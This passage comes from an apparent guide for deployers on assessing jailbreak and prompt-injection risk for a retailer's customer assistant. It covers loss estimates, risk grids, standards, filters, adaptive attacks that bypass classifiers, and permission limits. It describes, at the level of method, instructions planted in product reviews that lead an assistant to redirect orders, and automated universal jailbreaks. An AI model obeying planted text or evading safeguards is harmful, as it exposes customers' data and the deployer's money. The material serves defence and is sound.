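| 1% | 1 | €40 | €2,000 | €2,040 | €40 |
| 5% | 5 | €200 | €10,000 | €10,200 | €200 |
| 20% | 20 | €800 | €40,000 | €40,800 | €800 |

The totals differ by a factor of twenty, but removing access to the records is the better choice in every row because the number of successes multiplies both kinds of loss equally. The 1% chance of reaching the records is also a guess, but it could be much too high without changing the choice. Removing access saves more than halving the success rate as long as leaked records cost more than €40 per success on average. At €200,000 a leak, that requires a chance above 0.02%, a fiftieth of the figure in the example.

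The success rate does matter when the retailer decides whether a control is worth its price. If restricting access cost €5,000 a month in extra work for staff, it would pay for itself only if more than 2.5% of attacks succeeded. A separate account with narrower permissions should cost far less than that, so the retailer can go ahead without first working out the success rate.

A success rate from a test is still only a rough guide to what will happen in use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review of how organisations manage the risks of the most advanced models, cautions that test results alone are not a measure of risk. It also cites evidence that small differences in wording or set-up can change the results considerably. A tester who gets through in 5% of attempts may be better or worse at it than the retailer's attackers, which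 is a good reason to write a range on the form.

### What the sum leaves out

In about 95% of months, the retailer will lose nothing from leaks of customer records. In the others it will lose €200,000 or more, so no month will match the €10,000 average. Over a year, the chance of at least one such leak is about 45%. One shop might be able to pay a €200,000 bill, while another with the same expected loss would have to close. The form should therefore show the largest plausible loss beside the average, and whether the organisation could survive it.

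Estimates for rare events are also the weakest. Ziosi and colleagues note that past data are sparse or absent for severe, unlikely harms, so organisations may have to rely on structured expert judgement. They add that researchers have yet to explore properly the limits of this method for advanced AI. For a kitchen shop, structured expert judgement probably means asking its insurer and its lawyer what a leak of that size would cost.

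The hostile share is hard to estimate even with good records. If an employee reads 200 randomly chosen conversations and finds no attacks, the true share could still be as high as about 1.5% (at the usual 95% confidence level), which would mean 3,000 hostile conversations a month instead of 100. Attack rates also change over time. When someone posts a working trick on a forum, the hostile share and the success rate rise together, perhaps within hours, so an average from quiet months is a poor estimate for the week that follows.

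Prompt injection needs its own line in the estimate. One product review containing planted instructions can affect every customer whose question leads the assistant to read it, even though none of those customers is hostile. The assessor should therefore base this line on conversations in which the assistant reads planted instructions, rather than on hostile conversations.

The loss formula's most serious omission is harm to other people. If a fraudster uses the assistant to write convincing messages to victims, the retailer may lose nothing, and the formula gives zero. The €200,000 for customer records covers only the retailer's legal advice, letters to customers and lost trade. It doesn't include the harm to a woman whose violent former partner obtains her new address. Ziosi and colleagues note that general risk standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives,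 while safety standards define it by the probability and severity of harm to people. The loss formula fits the first definition, so the impact field needs a separate entry, in words, for harm to people.

If the assessment put a price on the woman's safety and added it to the total, the result would depend almost entirely on that price. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate resources. They also note that risk standards do not require a single value. A plain sentence such as "a stranger could find out where a customer lives" gives the decision-maker more useful information than an invented sum.

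### Coloured grids

Many organisations rate risks on a coloured grid, also called a risk matrix, with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. An assessor picks a category for each and reads off a colour. A simple version for the retailer, again with illustrative figures, might look like this:

| How often | Under €1,000 each time | €1,000 to €50,000 | Over €50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
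| More than once a month | Amber (refunds) | Red | Red |
| Once a year to once a month | Green | Amber | Red |
| Less than once a year | Green | Green | Amber (customer records) |

With a 5% success rate, improper refunds happen five times a month at €40 each, and a leak of customer records happens about once in twenty months at €200,000. Both risks are rated amber, although the expected loss from the leak is fifty times larger. If the retailer moved the lowest boundary on impact from €1,000 to €25, refunds would be rated red and rank above the leak, even though nothing about the assistant had changed.

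*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that these faults are general. If someone picks two hazards at random, a typical grid will clearly and correctly show which is the greater risk only in a small minority of cases, for example under 10%. It can give the same rating to risks of very different size, which Cox calls range compression, and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. Two people can also give opposite ratings to the same risk, because they have to interpret the categories for themselves. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, decisions based on a grid can be worse than random ones. Jailbreaks of the retailer's assistant follow that pattern, which a blog post explaining Cox's argument calls quite common (Eight to Late, 2009).

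People also introduce errors when they fill in a grid. A review in JPT, a petroleum industry magazine, examined 30 technical papers that presented grids as best practice. It lists centring bias, the tendency to choose middle categories over extreme ones, among the known faults. An assessor who is unsure about customer records may choose "medium", and the form then does not record the €200,000.

A grid needs much the same guesses as the sum, but afterwards nobody can see them or test what happens if they are wrong. An assessor who puts refunds in the top row, for example, has already guessed that they happen more than once a month. Grids remain popular all the same. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), which is critical of them, mentions their simplicity, their traffic-light colours, and the belief that they are the right tool when there is little or no data. That belief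 sounds persuasive to deployers because they rarely have much data on jailbreaks.

The case against grids has limits too. Cox's results are mathematical, and he observed that little research had rigorously tested whether grids improve real decisions. No such research has tested the expected loss formula for jailbreaks either. A grid can also include harms that have no price, provided its impact categories cover harm to people as well as financial loss. If the company requires a grid for its other risks, the retailer can calculate the expected loss first, then place each scenario on the grid and write the figures next to the colour.

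A published jailbreak rating cannot replace the impact field. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, for example, rates how dangerous a technique is in cybersecurity, but the retailer's loss depends on what its own assistant can access.

### Owner, decision and reopening

The owner should be one person with the authority to turn off a connection or take the assistant offline. Under the final draft of ISO/IEC's standard, organisations should consider a person's experience, the relevance of their role and their access to information when assigning responsibilities. At the retailer, these criteria favour the head of customer service over a developer, because customer service knows the refund rules and hears complaints first. A committee can advise, but staff need one person to call if someone posts a working jailbreak on a Saturday.

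Before deciding, the owner compares the residual risk with what the organisation is willing to accept. Ziosi and colleagues describe how safety engineers often sort risks into those that nothing can justify, those to reduce as far as is reasonably practicable, and those low enough to accept. The retailer could treat a stranger's access to customers' addresses as unjustifiable and require the separate account before launch. It could accept an expected €200 a month in improper refunds, since stopping them would mean turning away some customers with genuine complaints.

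Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole system unacceptable. Some established methods allow an organisation to accept an added risk if it achieves an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. That may be reasonable when only the retailer's own money is at risk, but savings on refunds don't help a customer whose address has leaked. A deployer is better off with a simple rule that any unacceptable scenario blocks the launch until someone fixes it.

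The decision field should include the options the owner rejected and why, as Barrett and colleagues recommend. If the retailer decided against requiring staff approval for every refund because it would delay them, a later owner can use the record to reconsider that choice when circumstances change.

Managers outside the technical team also need to see the result. Witte (2026), in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a NIST draft published in October, recommends feeding technology risk registers (running lists of known risks) into the risk profile of the whole enterprise. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the bulletin announcing the draft, favours describing technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them with other risks. A director may not know what to make of a 5% attack success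 rate, but can compare €200 a month with what the shop loses to ordinary returns fraud.

An assessment describes the system on one day, so the last field lists the events that make it out of date. The UK Code requires deployers to repeat their threat modelling whenever they add or change a setting. The final draft of ISO/IEC's standard has a longer list, which includes changes to the system's users, data, performance and surroundings, and to laws and contracts. The draft recommends finishing the new assessment before making the change. This works for a new tool because the retailer chooses when to connect it.

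It doesn't work when the provider updates the model on its own schedule, or when someone reports a jailbreak. For these cases, the form should set a deadline for reassessment, perhaps two working days, and state what the owner will switch off in the meantime. The owner need not redo all twelve fields. After a reported jailbreak, for instance, the owner will mainly need to update the hostile share and the success rate. If the success rate rose from 5% to 20%, the retailer's expected loss would be €800 a month with the separate account in place and €40,800 without it.

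### The ISO and NIST methods

Several established methods cover parts of this template, and an organisation that already uses one can add the missing fields to it. ISO/IEC 42005, the standard on impact assessment, includes an example template. Standards Australia's *AI system impact assessment* (2025) adopts that standard's text unchanged and lists the template's headings. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk in general, and Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2023) sets out its steps. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary and groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

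The table shows the closest match for each part of the jailbreak template.

| Jailbreak template | ISO/IEC 42005 | ISO/IEC 23894 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and users | Purpose; intended and unintended uses | Scope and context | Map: purposes, users and settings |
| Model and supplier | Information on algorithms and models | Risk sources | Govern: third-party software and data |
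| What it can read and do | Functionalities and capabilities; data | Assets and their value | Map: risks of each component |
| Attackers and harm scenarios | Reasonably foreseeable misuse; harms | Events, outcomes and consequences | Map: impacts on people and organisations |
| Existing controls | Measures to address harms | Identification of controls | Manage: responses to risks |
| Likelihood and impact | Impact scales; no heading for likelihood | Assessment of both | Map: likelihood and magnitude |
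| Owner and decision | Responsibilities; approval process | Roles; evaluation and treatment | Govern: roles; Manage: whether to proceed |
| Reopening | Timing; monitoring and review | Monitoring and review | Manage: regular monitoring |

ISO/IEC 42005 is most useful for assessing harm to people, which the loss formula handles least well. In the published version, its stated subject is the effects of AI on individuals, groups and societies, and the results are meant to feed into an organisation's wider risk assessment. Its headings for benefits and harms include privacy, safety and fairness, so a retailer using it would consider the customer whose address leaks. It has no obvious place for refund fraud against the retailer itself.

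The definition of misuse in the final draft is also narrower than a deployer needs. ISO/IEC define reasonably foreseeable misuse as something that can result from "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". The definition covers a customer who keeps asking the assistant for an obscene limerick. But a thief who opens the chat only to collect addresses is hardly an intended user, and an outsider who plants text in a review may never use the assistant at all. A separate field for attackers lets the template cover both.

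ISO/IEC 23894 comes closest to the jailbreak template in the order of its steps. An organisation identifies what it has to protect, what could threaten it, which controls exist and what would follow if they failed, and then assesses consequences and likelihood before deciding what to do. The standard describes this process but leaves the organisation to design its own form. According to Ziosi and colleagues, existing AI risk standards, including this one, mainly address systems built for a narrow task and largely predate general-purpose models. A general-purpose assistant has many more possible misuses than, say, a program that predicts product demand.

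Under NIST's framework, as Barrett and colleagues set it out, organisations should document the risks that they will not or cannot measure. The retailer can therefore write "unknown" for its hostile share, with a range and a note on how it might find out, instead of a made-up number. The framework also lists four possible responses to a risk: mitigating it, transferring it (for example, through insurance), avoiding it or accepting it. Removing access to customer records is avoidance, which assessors can easily overlook when they think only about making the model more resistant. NIST is revising the framework, so an organisation that copies its numbering into a form may have to update the form.

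Cost and effort will influence which method a small firm picks. NIST's framework is free to read, whereas Standards Australia charges 213.50 Australian dollars for its edition of ISO/IEC 42005. Whoever issues a template should also test it with the people who will complete it. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024) found no systematic effort to do this with both AI practitioners and compliance experts. The research team designed its own template with 14 practitioners and six compliance experts, completed it for an AI meeting assistant at a large technology company, and then ran a study with eight practitioners. A trial of that size would be feasible for a jailbreak template and should include someone who runs a small shop.

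## Filtering inputs and outputs

After completing the risk template, a deployer may find that some harm scenarios need another control. A filter is often the easiest to add because it checks the model's inputs and outputs without changing the model. The kitchen retailer has to decide whether to add its own checks alongside the provider's classifiers, and what should happen to a message that fails a check.

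### One message, from arrival to answer

Suppose a customer writes, "My pan never came. Please refund my new card, and tell me which address you sent it to." No filter can tell from the text alone whether the writer has moved house or broken into someone else's account.

Fixed rules come first because they take almost no computing power. They can, for example, stop messages that are too long or contain a card number. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the filters around Uber's customer-facing assistants, which remove 2.1% of the traffic by rejecting over-long inputs before any model processes them. The message about the pan is short, so it passes.

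An input classifier then scores the message, either for signs of an attack or for relevance to the assistant's job. Missing parcels and refunds are part of that job, so the message reaches the model, which looks up the order and drafts a reply that includes the delivery address.

An output classifier checks the model's draft, and some do so while the model is still writing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's original design, which pairs this kind of output classifier with an input classifier that catches attempts to get round it.

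The retailer's software can then allow the reply, block it, rewrite it or pass the conversation to a person. Here it might cut the address down to a postcode and send the request about the new card to customer service. Blocking the whole reply would be simpler, but an honest customer would still be without the pan and would get no answer. Some providers also switch to a weaker model, as Anthropic does when its classifiers flag a request to Fable 5. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic statement that it will give a reason for the refusal when it flags a request from another company's software. A deployer can log that reason and show its customer something more helpful than an error message.

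Each check adds delay. Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, lets customers run the input check either before the model starts or in parallel with it. The parallel option is faster, but an assistant with tools could issue a refund before the check finishes. The retailer can still use the parallel option if the refund tool waits for the result of the check.

Filtering only the user's input and the final output also misses what happens in between. An instruction planted in a product review enters after the input check, when the assistant reads the review, so the retailer has to filter that text separately. Uber's filters do not inspect the assistant's intermediate actions, and they judge one message at a time. Pal and colleagues list attacks spread over several messages among the threats their results do not cover.

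### Rules, classifiers and judges

Fixed rules cope badly with meaning. A kitchen shop that blocked the word "knife" would mostly block people who want to buy one.

Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples. Meta (Llama Guard), Alibaba (Qwen3Guard) and Google (ShieldGemma) publish theirs for anyone to download. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several classifiers on nine safety benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 and 4, Qwen3Guard and another open model, WildGuard, took between 29 and 74 milliseconds per check. The paper used F1 scores, which run to 100 and penalise both misses and false alarms, to measure how well the classifiers spotted harmful requests. Llama Guard 4 scored 65.5, while a mid-sized Qwen3Guard scored 83.7 on the looser of its two settings and 76.6 on the stricter one. Classifiers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict took 425 to 792 milliseconds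 and scored no higher than 81.0.

Microsoft sells a hosted alternative, *Azure AI Content Safety*, which detects violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm in text and images, with adjustable severity settings. Its Prompt Shields component checks users' messages and documents for attacks. Microsoft has since renamed the service Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane, according to a notice on *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety* (2025). On its *Prompt Shields* page, Microsoft lists the eight languages in which it trained and tested the component, and warns that quality may vary in others. Dutch and Polish are not on the list, so a shop with customers who speak those languages would have to test the component in them itself.

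Microsoft's list of harms does not include refund fraud. Most of the open classifiers have the same limitation because their categories are fixed. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that compared a dozen of them, lists only two that accept categories written by the user: OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and one from NVIDIA.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a language model used as a judge. The deployer writes a policy in ordinary language, and the model reasons about whether a message breaks it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach for nuanced subjects, for deployers without enough examples to train a classifier, and for cases where a well-explained verdict matters more than speed. A small retailer, for example, will probably have no labelled examples. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of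 good examples can still do better, and that the judge can be slow and expensive to run. Paying for the larger of the two versions may not help, since the smaller one scored slightly higher on one of OpenAI's two moderation tests and the same on the other.

| | Fixed rules | Trained classifier | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Almost nothing to run | One call to a small model per check | One call to a larger model, and more if it writes out its reasons |
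| Delay | Negligible | About 30 to 75 milliseconds for common open models | Under 100 milliseconds at Uber, where the judge returns a single word; longer with reasoning |
| Languages | Those in which someone has written rules | Those in the training data; others need testing | Those the underlying model handles, though not equally well |
| Upkeep | Someone adds exceptions by hand | Retraining when the policy changes | Editing the policy, then retesting |

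Uber tried four designs and chose a judge, because it could be moved to another assistant by changing the written policy. Comparing each message with stored examples was fastest, but someone had to maintain a set of examples for every assistant. A trained classifier did well on the assistants in its training data and worse on new ones. Combining stored examples with a judge was accurate but meant running two systems. The judge is an open model on Uber's own computers, since models reached through OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces could not consistently answer within 100 milliseconds. A small shop doesn't need to copy that choice, because a customer who already waits a few seconds for a reply will hardly notice another half second.

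The policy's content strongly affected the results. Pal and colleagues tested several versions on messages to and from four imaginary assistants, including one for banking and one for travel. A judge with only a general description of the assistant caught 92.6% of attacks but 57.3% of requests outside the assistant's job. With a list of forbidden things, it caught only 87.2% of attacks and 14.5% of out-of-scope requests. With a list of permitted things, revised once after the team studied its errors, it caught 97.0% of attacks and 93.5% of out-of-scope requests, and wrongly blocked 3.6% of legitimate messages. The attacks came mostly from templates, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the policies would stop an attacker who keeps trying. But it makes sense that listing what is permitted would work better for a shop, which can describe its own business far more easily than everything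 strangers might ask for.

The researchers conclude that adding a list of forbidden things to the list of permitted ones is not worthwhile. The addition cut the share of bad messages that got through from 4.7% to 2.0%, but it raised false blocks to 8.2%. A deployer that would be harmed more by a missed message might reasonably choose differently. The strict list also blocked 92.2% of messages that combined a proper request with an improper one, so a customer who asked about a missing pan and also requested a limerick would probably get no help with the pan.

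### Thresholds and safety margins

A classifier usually produces a score, and its operator sets the threshold above which it blocks. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also more innocent requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately sets its threshold low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless. The company calls this band of requests a safety margin, and made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch.

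For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Example | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by breaking in | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Block a large fraction, as part of the safety margin |
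| Benign use | Debugging | Allow, though some mistaken blocks will occur |

The margin gives some protection when a jailbreak partly works. A user who gets slightly past the threshold gets answers only to requests that Anthropic considered fairly harmless, and needs a stronger jailbreak to get answers to the dangerous ones.

In June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way past the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how much more often. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, which Anthropic knew about when it trained the classifier, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block jailbreaks that nobody has reported yet.

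A provider can narrow a margin later. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports about 85% fewer cases in which a biology question sent the user to a weaker model. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define harmful content, asked experts to comment, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

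Starting with strict filters suits a company worried about biological weapons, but most of the retailer's mistakes are much less harmful. Letting an obscene limerick through is embarrassing, while wrongly blocking a customer may lose a sale. The retailer should therefore set a separate threshold for each harm, strict for other people's addresses and lenient for rude poems.

### Anthropic's January 2026 classifiers

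*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed public test of a provider's filters. The system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe, a very simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity, screens every conversation. It adds almost no computation because the model has already produced that activity. When the probe flags an exchange, as it does for about 5.5% of traffic, a larger classifier checks the question and answer together. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange.

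A filter that reads the question and the answer together can catch answers that look harmless on their own. In an earlier round of tests, this change alone cut the rate at which attackers found serious weaknesses by more than half, but it increased computation by 50%. The probe brought computation back down. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the finished system needs about 1% extra computation, compared with 23.7% for the company's first version.

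Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to find a single technique that would make the finished system answer eight forbidden questions in detail. None succeeded, but one attack, found after 30 hours, got answers to more than five and counted as a high-risk vulnerability. To measure the effect on ordinary users, the team ran the system on real traffic for a month without letting it block anything. It would have refused 0.05% of queries. Some of those were presumably harmful, so the false positive rate should be slightly lower.

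Cunningham and colleagues call these the strongest results of the systems they tested, but the comparison rests on very few discoveries. Testers had found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the previous generation over 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to find 3.7, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none (if each discovery is independent). The finished system is probably stronger than that generation, but one vulnerability is not enough to show how much. Testers in the paid programme also found no complete universal jailbreak in an intermediate version, but experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

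Most deployers cannot copy the probe, because only the provider can see a hosted model's internal activity. They can still use the same staged design, running a check that needs little compute on everything and a slower judge on whatever that check flags.

### Why most alerts are false

The retailer's risk assessment uses illustrative figures of 200,000 conversations a month with its assistant, 100 of them hostile. Suppose, also for illustration, that a filter catches 95% of the hostile conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the 199,900 harmless ones. It would raise 95 correct alerts and 1,999 false ones, so only about 4.5% of the 2,094 alerts would be correct.

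The retailer's filter would be good by current standards. *DARWIN* (2026) reports that its classifier, which the researchers kept retraining on new attacks, caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe content across nine benchmarks and beat every rival they tested. Uber's filters wrongly block fewer than 1% of legitimate messages in production. Most of the retailer's alerts are false because harmless conversations outnumber hostile ones by almost 2,000 to one.

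A higher catch rate would barely increase the share of alerts that are real. If the filter caught all 100 hostile conversations, 4.8% of alerts would be real. If it instead wrongly flagged only 0.05% of harmless conversations, there would be about 100 false alerts, and nearly half of all alerts would be real. A deployer comparing products should therefore ask for the false positive rate on traffic like its own. Vendors can't know this rate until somebody tries the filter on such traffic.

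The retailer can use the same figures to decide what an alert should do. Once the assistant has its own limited account on the order system, the expected loss is €200 a month in improper refunds. A filter that stopped 95% of successful attacks would save €190 of that, or less than ten cents for each customer it wrongly flagged. Blocking those customers outright would almost certainly cost more in lost sales than the filter saved. The filter might also stop fewer than 95% of successful attacks, because attacks that work on the model may be better than average at getting past the filter too.

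So an alert about refunds should trigger a mild response, such as a request to rephrase or a pause on the refund tool. An automatic ban would block about 20 honest customers for every attacker it caught. This calculation leaves out harm to other people, so a possible leak of someone's address can justify a stricter response.

### What a second filter adds

A deployer can use a second filter to confirm alerts before acting on them. If the second filter upholds 95% of the retailer's real alerts and 5% of the false ones, about 190 alerts remain, of which 47% are real. But the number of hostile conversations missed each month rises from five to about ten. The second filter may also uphold more than 5% of the false alerts, since the harmless messages that the first filter wrongly flagged are likely to be hard to classify.

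Letting either filter block on its own has the opposite effect. If each filter misses 5% of attacks and their failures are independent, together they miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The retailer would miss about three hostile conversations a year instead of sixty. But if both filters fail on the same messages, they still miss 5% together, and the second filter adds only cost and false alerts. If each has a false positive rate of 1%, the pair could wrongly flag up to 2% of harmless conversations, or nearly 4,000 a month.

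Real pairs fall between these extremes. Cunningham and colleagues measured how closely their classifiers' scores agreed on about 7,000 exchanges from jailbreak attempts. The probe agreed less with an ordinary classifier than two ordinary classifiers agreed with each other, although all of them had learned from similar data. Combining the probe with one ordinary classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two ordinary classifiers, and used less compute. The probe seems to be the better addition because it reads the model's internal activity, which the ordinary classifiers do not.

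The most useful addition to the retailer's text filter is probably a check that doesn't read text. The order system can confirm whether the courier delivered the pan, and the customer can't change that record by rewording a message.

### Attackers who adapt

A filter that missed 5% of attacks in last month's test may miss more of the new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each defence. These attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Two defences that relied on extra instructions to the model let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but over 95% of the adapted ones. The paper assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, which overstates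 the danger from a customer trying to get a free product. Still, a vendor's test on a fixed list of old attacks is weak evidence that a product works.

Providers' filters have held up better than these, but not indefinitely. In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues) reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers and beat the input classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5. By May, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) had tested the same attack on three Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5, using 25 harmful biology questions. Between 92% and 100% of the attempts got past Anthropic's latest deployed classifier, and the models lost less than 5% of their ability. This greatly weakens the reassurance from January's 1,736 hours of testing, most of which measured what people could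 find by hand.

Davies and colleagues found that the attack sets off many flags while someone is developing it, which defenders can use as a warning. They recommend monitoring across many conversations as well as filtering each one. A deployer that throws away its filter's flags, or never links them to an account, loses that warning.

Ordinary open classifiers offer less protection. *Red-TTT* (2026) trained an automated attacker against a small open model, and the attacker succeeded 77.5% of the time with no filter. When one of three open classifiers checked the inputs, it still succeeded 59% to 63% of the time. Using a classifier from a different company than the model's made little difference. A deployer that adds a free classifier to an open-weight model should therefore expect it to stop casual attempts and a minority of determined ones.

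Filters can still slow attacks down. UK AISI found that the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Most of the retailer's attackers are not experts and will not spend hours trying to get a refund. The filter is good enough if it makes them give up, provided that the few who persist can't reach anything valuable.

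### When to add a filter to the provider's

The provider's list of exclusions is a good starting point for deciding what to filter. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers for Fable 5 don't cover fraud and scams without malware, automated purchasing or the theft of cryptocurrency wallets, though separate classifiers cover some of the exclusions. Anthropic also doesn't try to stop users from getting the model to reveal its instructions. Fraud and automated purchasing are everyday problems for the retailer, so it has to cover them itself. The instructions are easier to deal with, because the retailer can keep secrets out of them.

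A deployer should add its own filter when a harm scenario falls outside the provider's coverage and no simpler control removes it. It should also do so if it runs an open-weight model, which comes without the provider's classifiers, or if its users need more protection than adults in general, as with the homework helper for children. The retailer's internal tool for drafting product descriptions meets none of these conditions, so the provider's default filters and an employee who reads each draft are enough.

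For the customer assistant, the retailer could begin with an output rule that hides full addresses and a judge that compares requests with a short list of permitted tasks. It should check what the provider already blocks before paying for a general violence classifier, which might also flag harmless questions about boning knives.

Before any filter affects customers, the retailer should run it silently for a few weeks and count how many honest people it would have flagged. Uber does this with every new version of its policy. A person reviews the change first, and Uber keeps the previous version ready in case the new one performs badly. Uber also keeps the examples that prompted a change separate from those it uses to test the result, because a policy adjusted to fit particular mistakes will do well on them. The retailer can do the same with a spreadsheet of a few hundred old conversations,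 using half to adjust the policy and half to test it. The spreadsheet should include enough conversations in each language its customers use.

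## Limiting users, tools and data

Filters miss some attacks, so a deployer also has to decide how much a jailbroken system could do. The deployer can limit who uses the system, what its tools can do and which records they can reach. These limits hold even when the model has stopped following its instructions. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, notes that an agent's failure can do more damage when its user has granted it more permissions.

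### Where to enforce the refund limit

Suppose the kitchen retailer lets its assistant refund up to €100 without involving staff. (All the retailer's figures are illustrative.) If that limit is written only in the assistant's instructions, a jailbroken model may disregard it. The payment system has to enforce the limit, because an access control must work even when the model doesn't follow its instructions.

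To make a refund, the assistant sends the payment system a short request with an order number and an amount. Before any money moves, the payment system can check that:

1. the order belongs to the customer who is logged in;
2. the customer paid for it and has not already had a refund;
3. the amount is no more than the price paid, and no more than €100;
4. the money is going back to the card that paid.

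The payment system takes these facts from the login and the retailer's own records, so nothing the customer types can change them. A customer who has completely jailbroken the assistant can make it request a €5,000 refund, but the payment system will still reject it. The assistant's instructions should still include the limit, so that it doesn't promise refunds it can't make.

Someone with few permissions can get a program with many to act for them, which security specialists call the "confused deputy" problem. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with five other cyber security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives a hypothetical example in which a user outside the IT team asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it and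 nothing checks the user's. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) also warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there.

The €100 limit doesn't detect customers who lie about a broken pan, and it does little if someone posts a working trick online. If 1,000 customers each use the trick to get €90 back on a genuine order, the retailer loses €90,000 even though every refund is under the limit. The payment system therefore also needs a daily ceiling on total refunds. If the assistant normally pays out about €5,000 a day, a ceiling of €8,000 would stop most of that loss. The ceiling will sometimes hold up honest refunds, probably in January when people return Christmas presents, so someone on duty needs the authority to raise it.

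### What each control prevents and costs

| Control | What it prevents | What it costs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified accounts | Anonymous attempts | A login step, which some shoppers abandon | Stolen accounts |
| Rate limits | Trying hundreds of rewordings | Interruptions to some long, honest conversations | Attackers with many accounts; finished jailbreaks that work first time |
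| Suspension of repeat offenders | The same attacker coming back every day | Staff time for checks and appeals | New accounts; honest customers whom a filter keeps flagging |
| Least privilege for tools | Actions the job never required | Set-up work, and a review for each new tool | Misuse of the tools that remain |
| Caps on value | Large losses | Staff must handle anything above the cap | Many small losses, if there is no cap on the total |
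| Permission checks outside the model | Actions the user has no right to request | Software development | Badly written rules; errors in the records |
| Separation of customers' data | One customer reading another's records | Rebuilding tools that search every order | Stolen accounts; memory that the assistant shares between customers |
| Human approval | Large or irreversible mistakes | Wages and delay | Reviewers who stop reading |

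The retailer can let anyone ask general product questions, such as which pans work on an induction hob, without logging in, because the answers are public. The assistant should ask for a login only when the conversation turns to orders or refunds. For changes an account thief would want to make, such as a new delivery address, the retailer can also send a code to the customer's phone.

Rate limits matter because attackers can try again. In the retailer's risk assessment, 5% of hostile conversations succeed. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. Real attackers learn from refusals, so their chances may rise faster. Refused refund requests are worth counting separately from ordinary messages, since an honest customer might send thirty messages about a purchase but will rarely ask for the same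 refund ten times. Counting by payment card as well as by account makes it harder to get around the limit by opening a new account.

Suspension needs more care, because most of a filter's alerts are false. Waiting for several alerts only partly helps, because a customer who writes in a language the filter handles badly may trigger one in every conversation and look like a repeat offender. An employee should read the conversations before suspending anyone. The first step can be to turn off automatic refunds for that account, so the customer can still shop and get refunds from a person.

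The safest way to separate customers' data is to prevent the assistant from choosing which customer's records it retrieves. If the order tool accepts a customer number from the assistant, a jailbroken assistant can supply someone else's. The retailer can remove that field and have its software take the number from the login, so that the assistant can request only that customer's orders. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe the same mistake in an office calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

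### How one bypass becomes a chain of actions

A jailbroken agent can act on its own bad answer and carry on, whereas a person has to act on a chatbot's answer. Suppose a customer asks whether a pan is dishwasher-safe, and the assistant reads a review containing planted instructions. It might then look up the customer's order, change the delivery address and send a replacement pan to a stranger. The assistant takes each of these steps for honest customers every day, so a check that looks at one step at a time may find nothing wrong.

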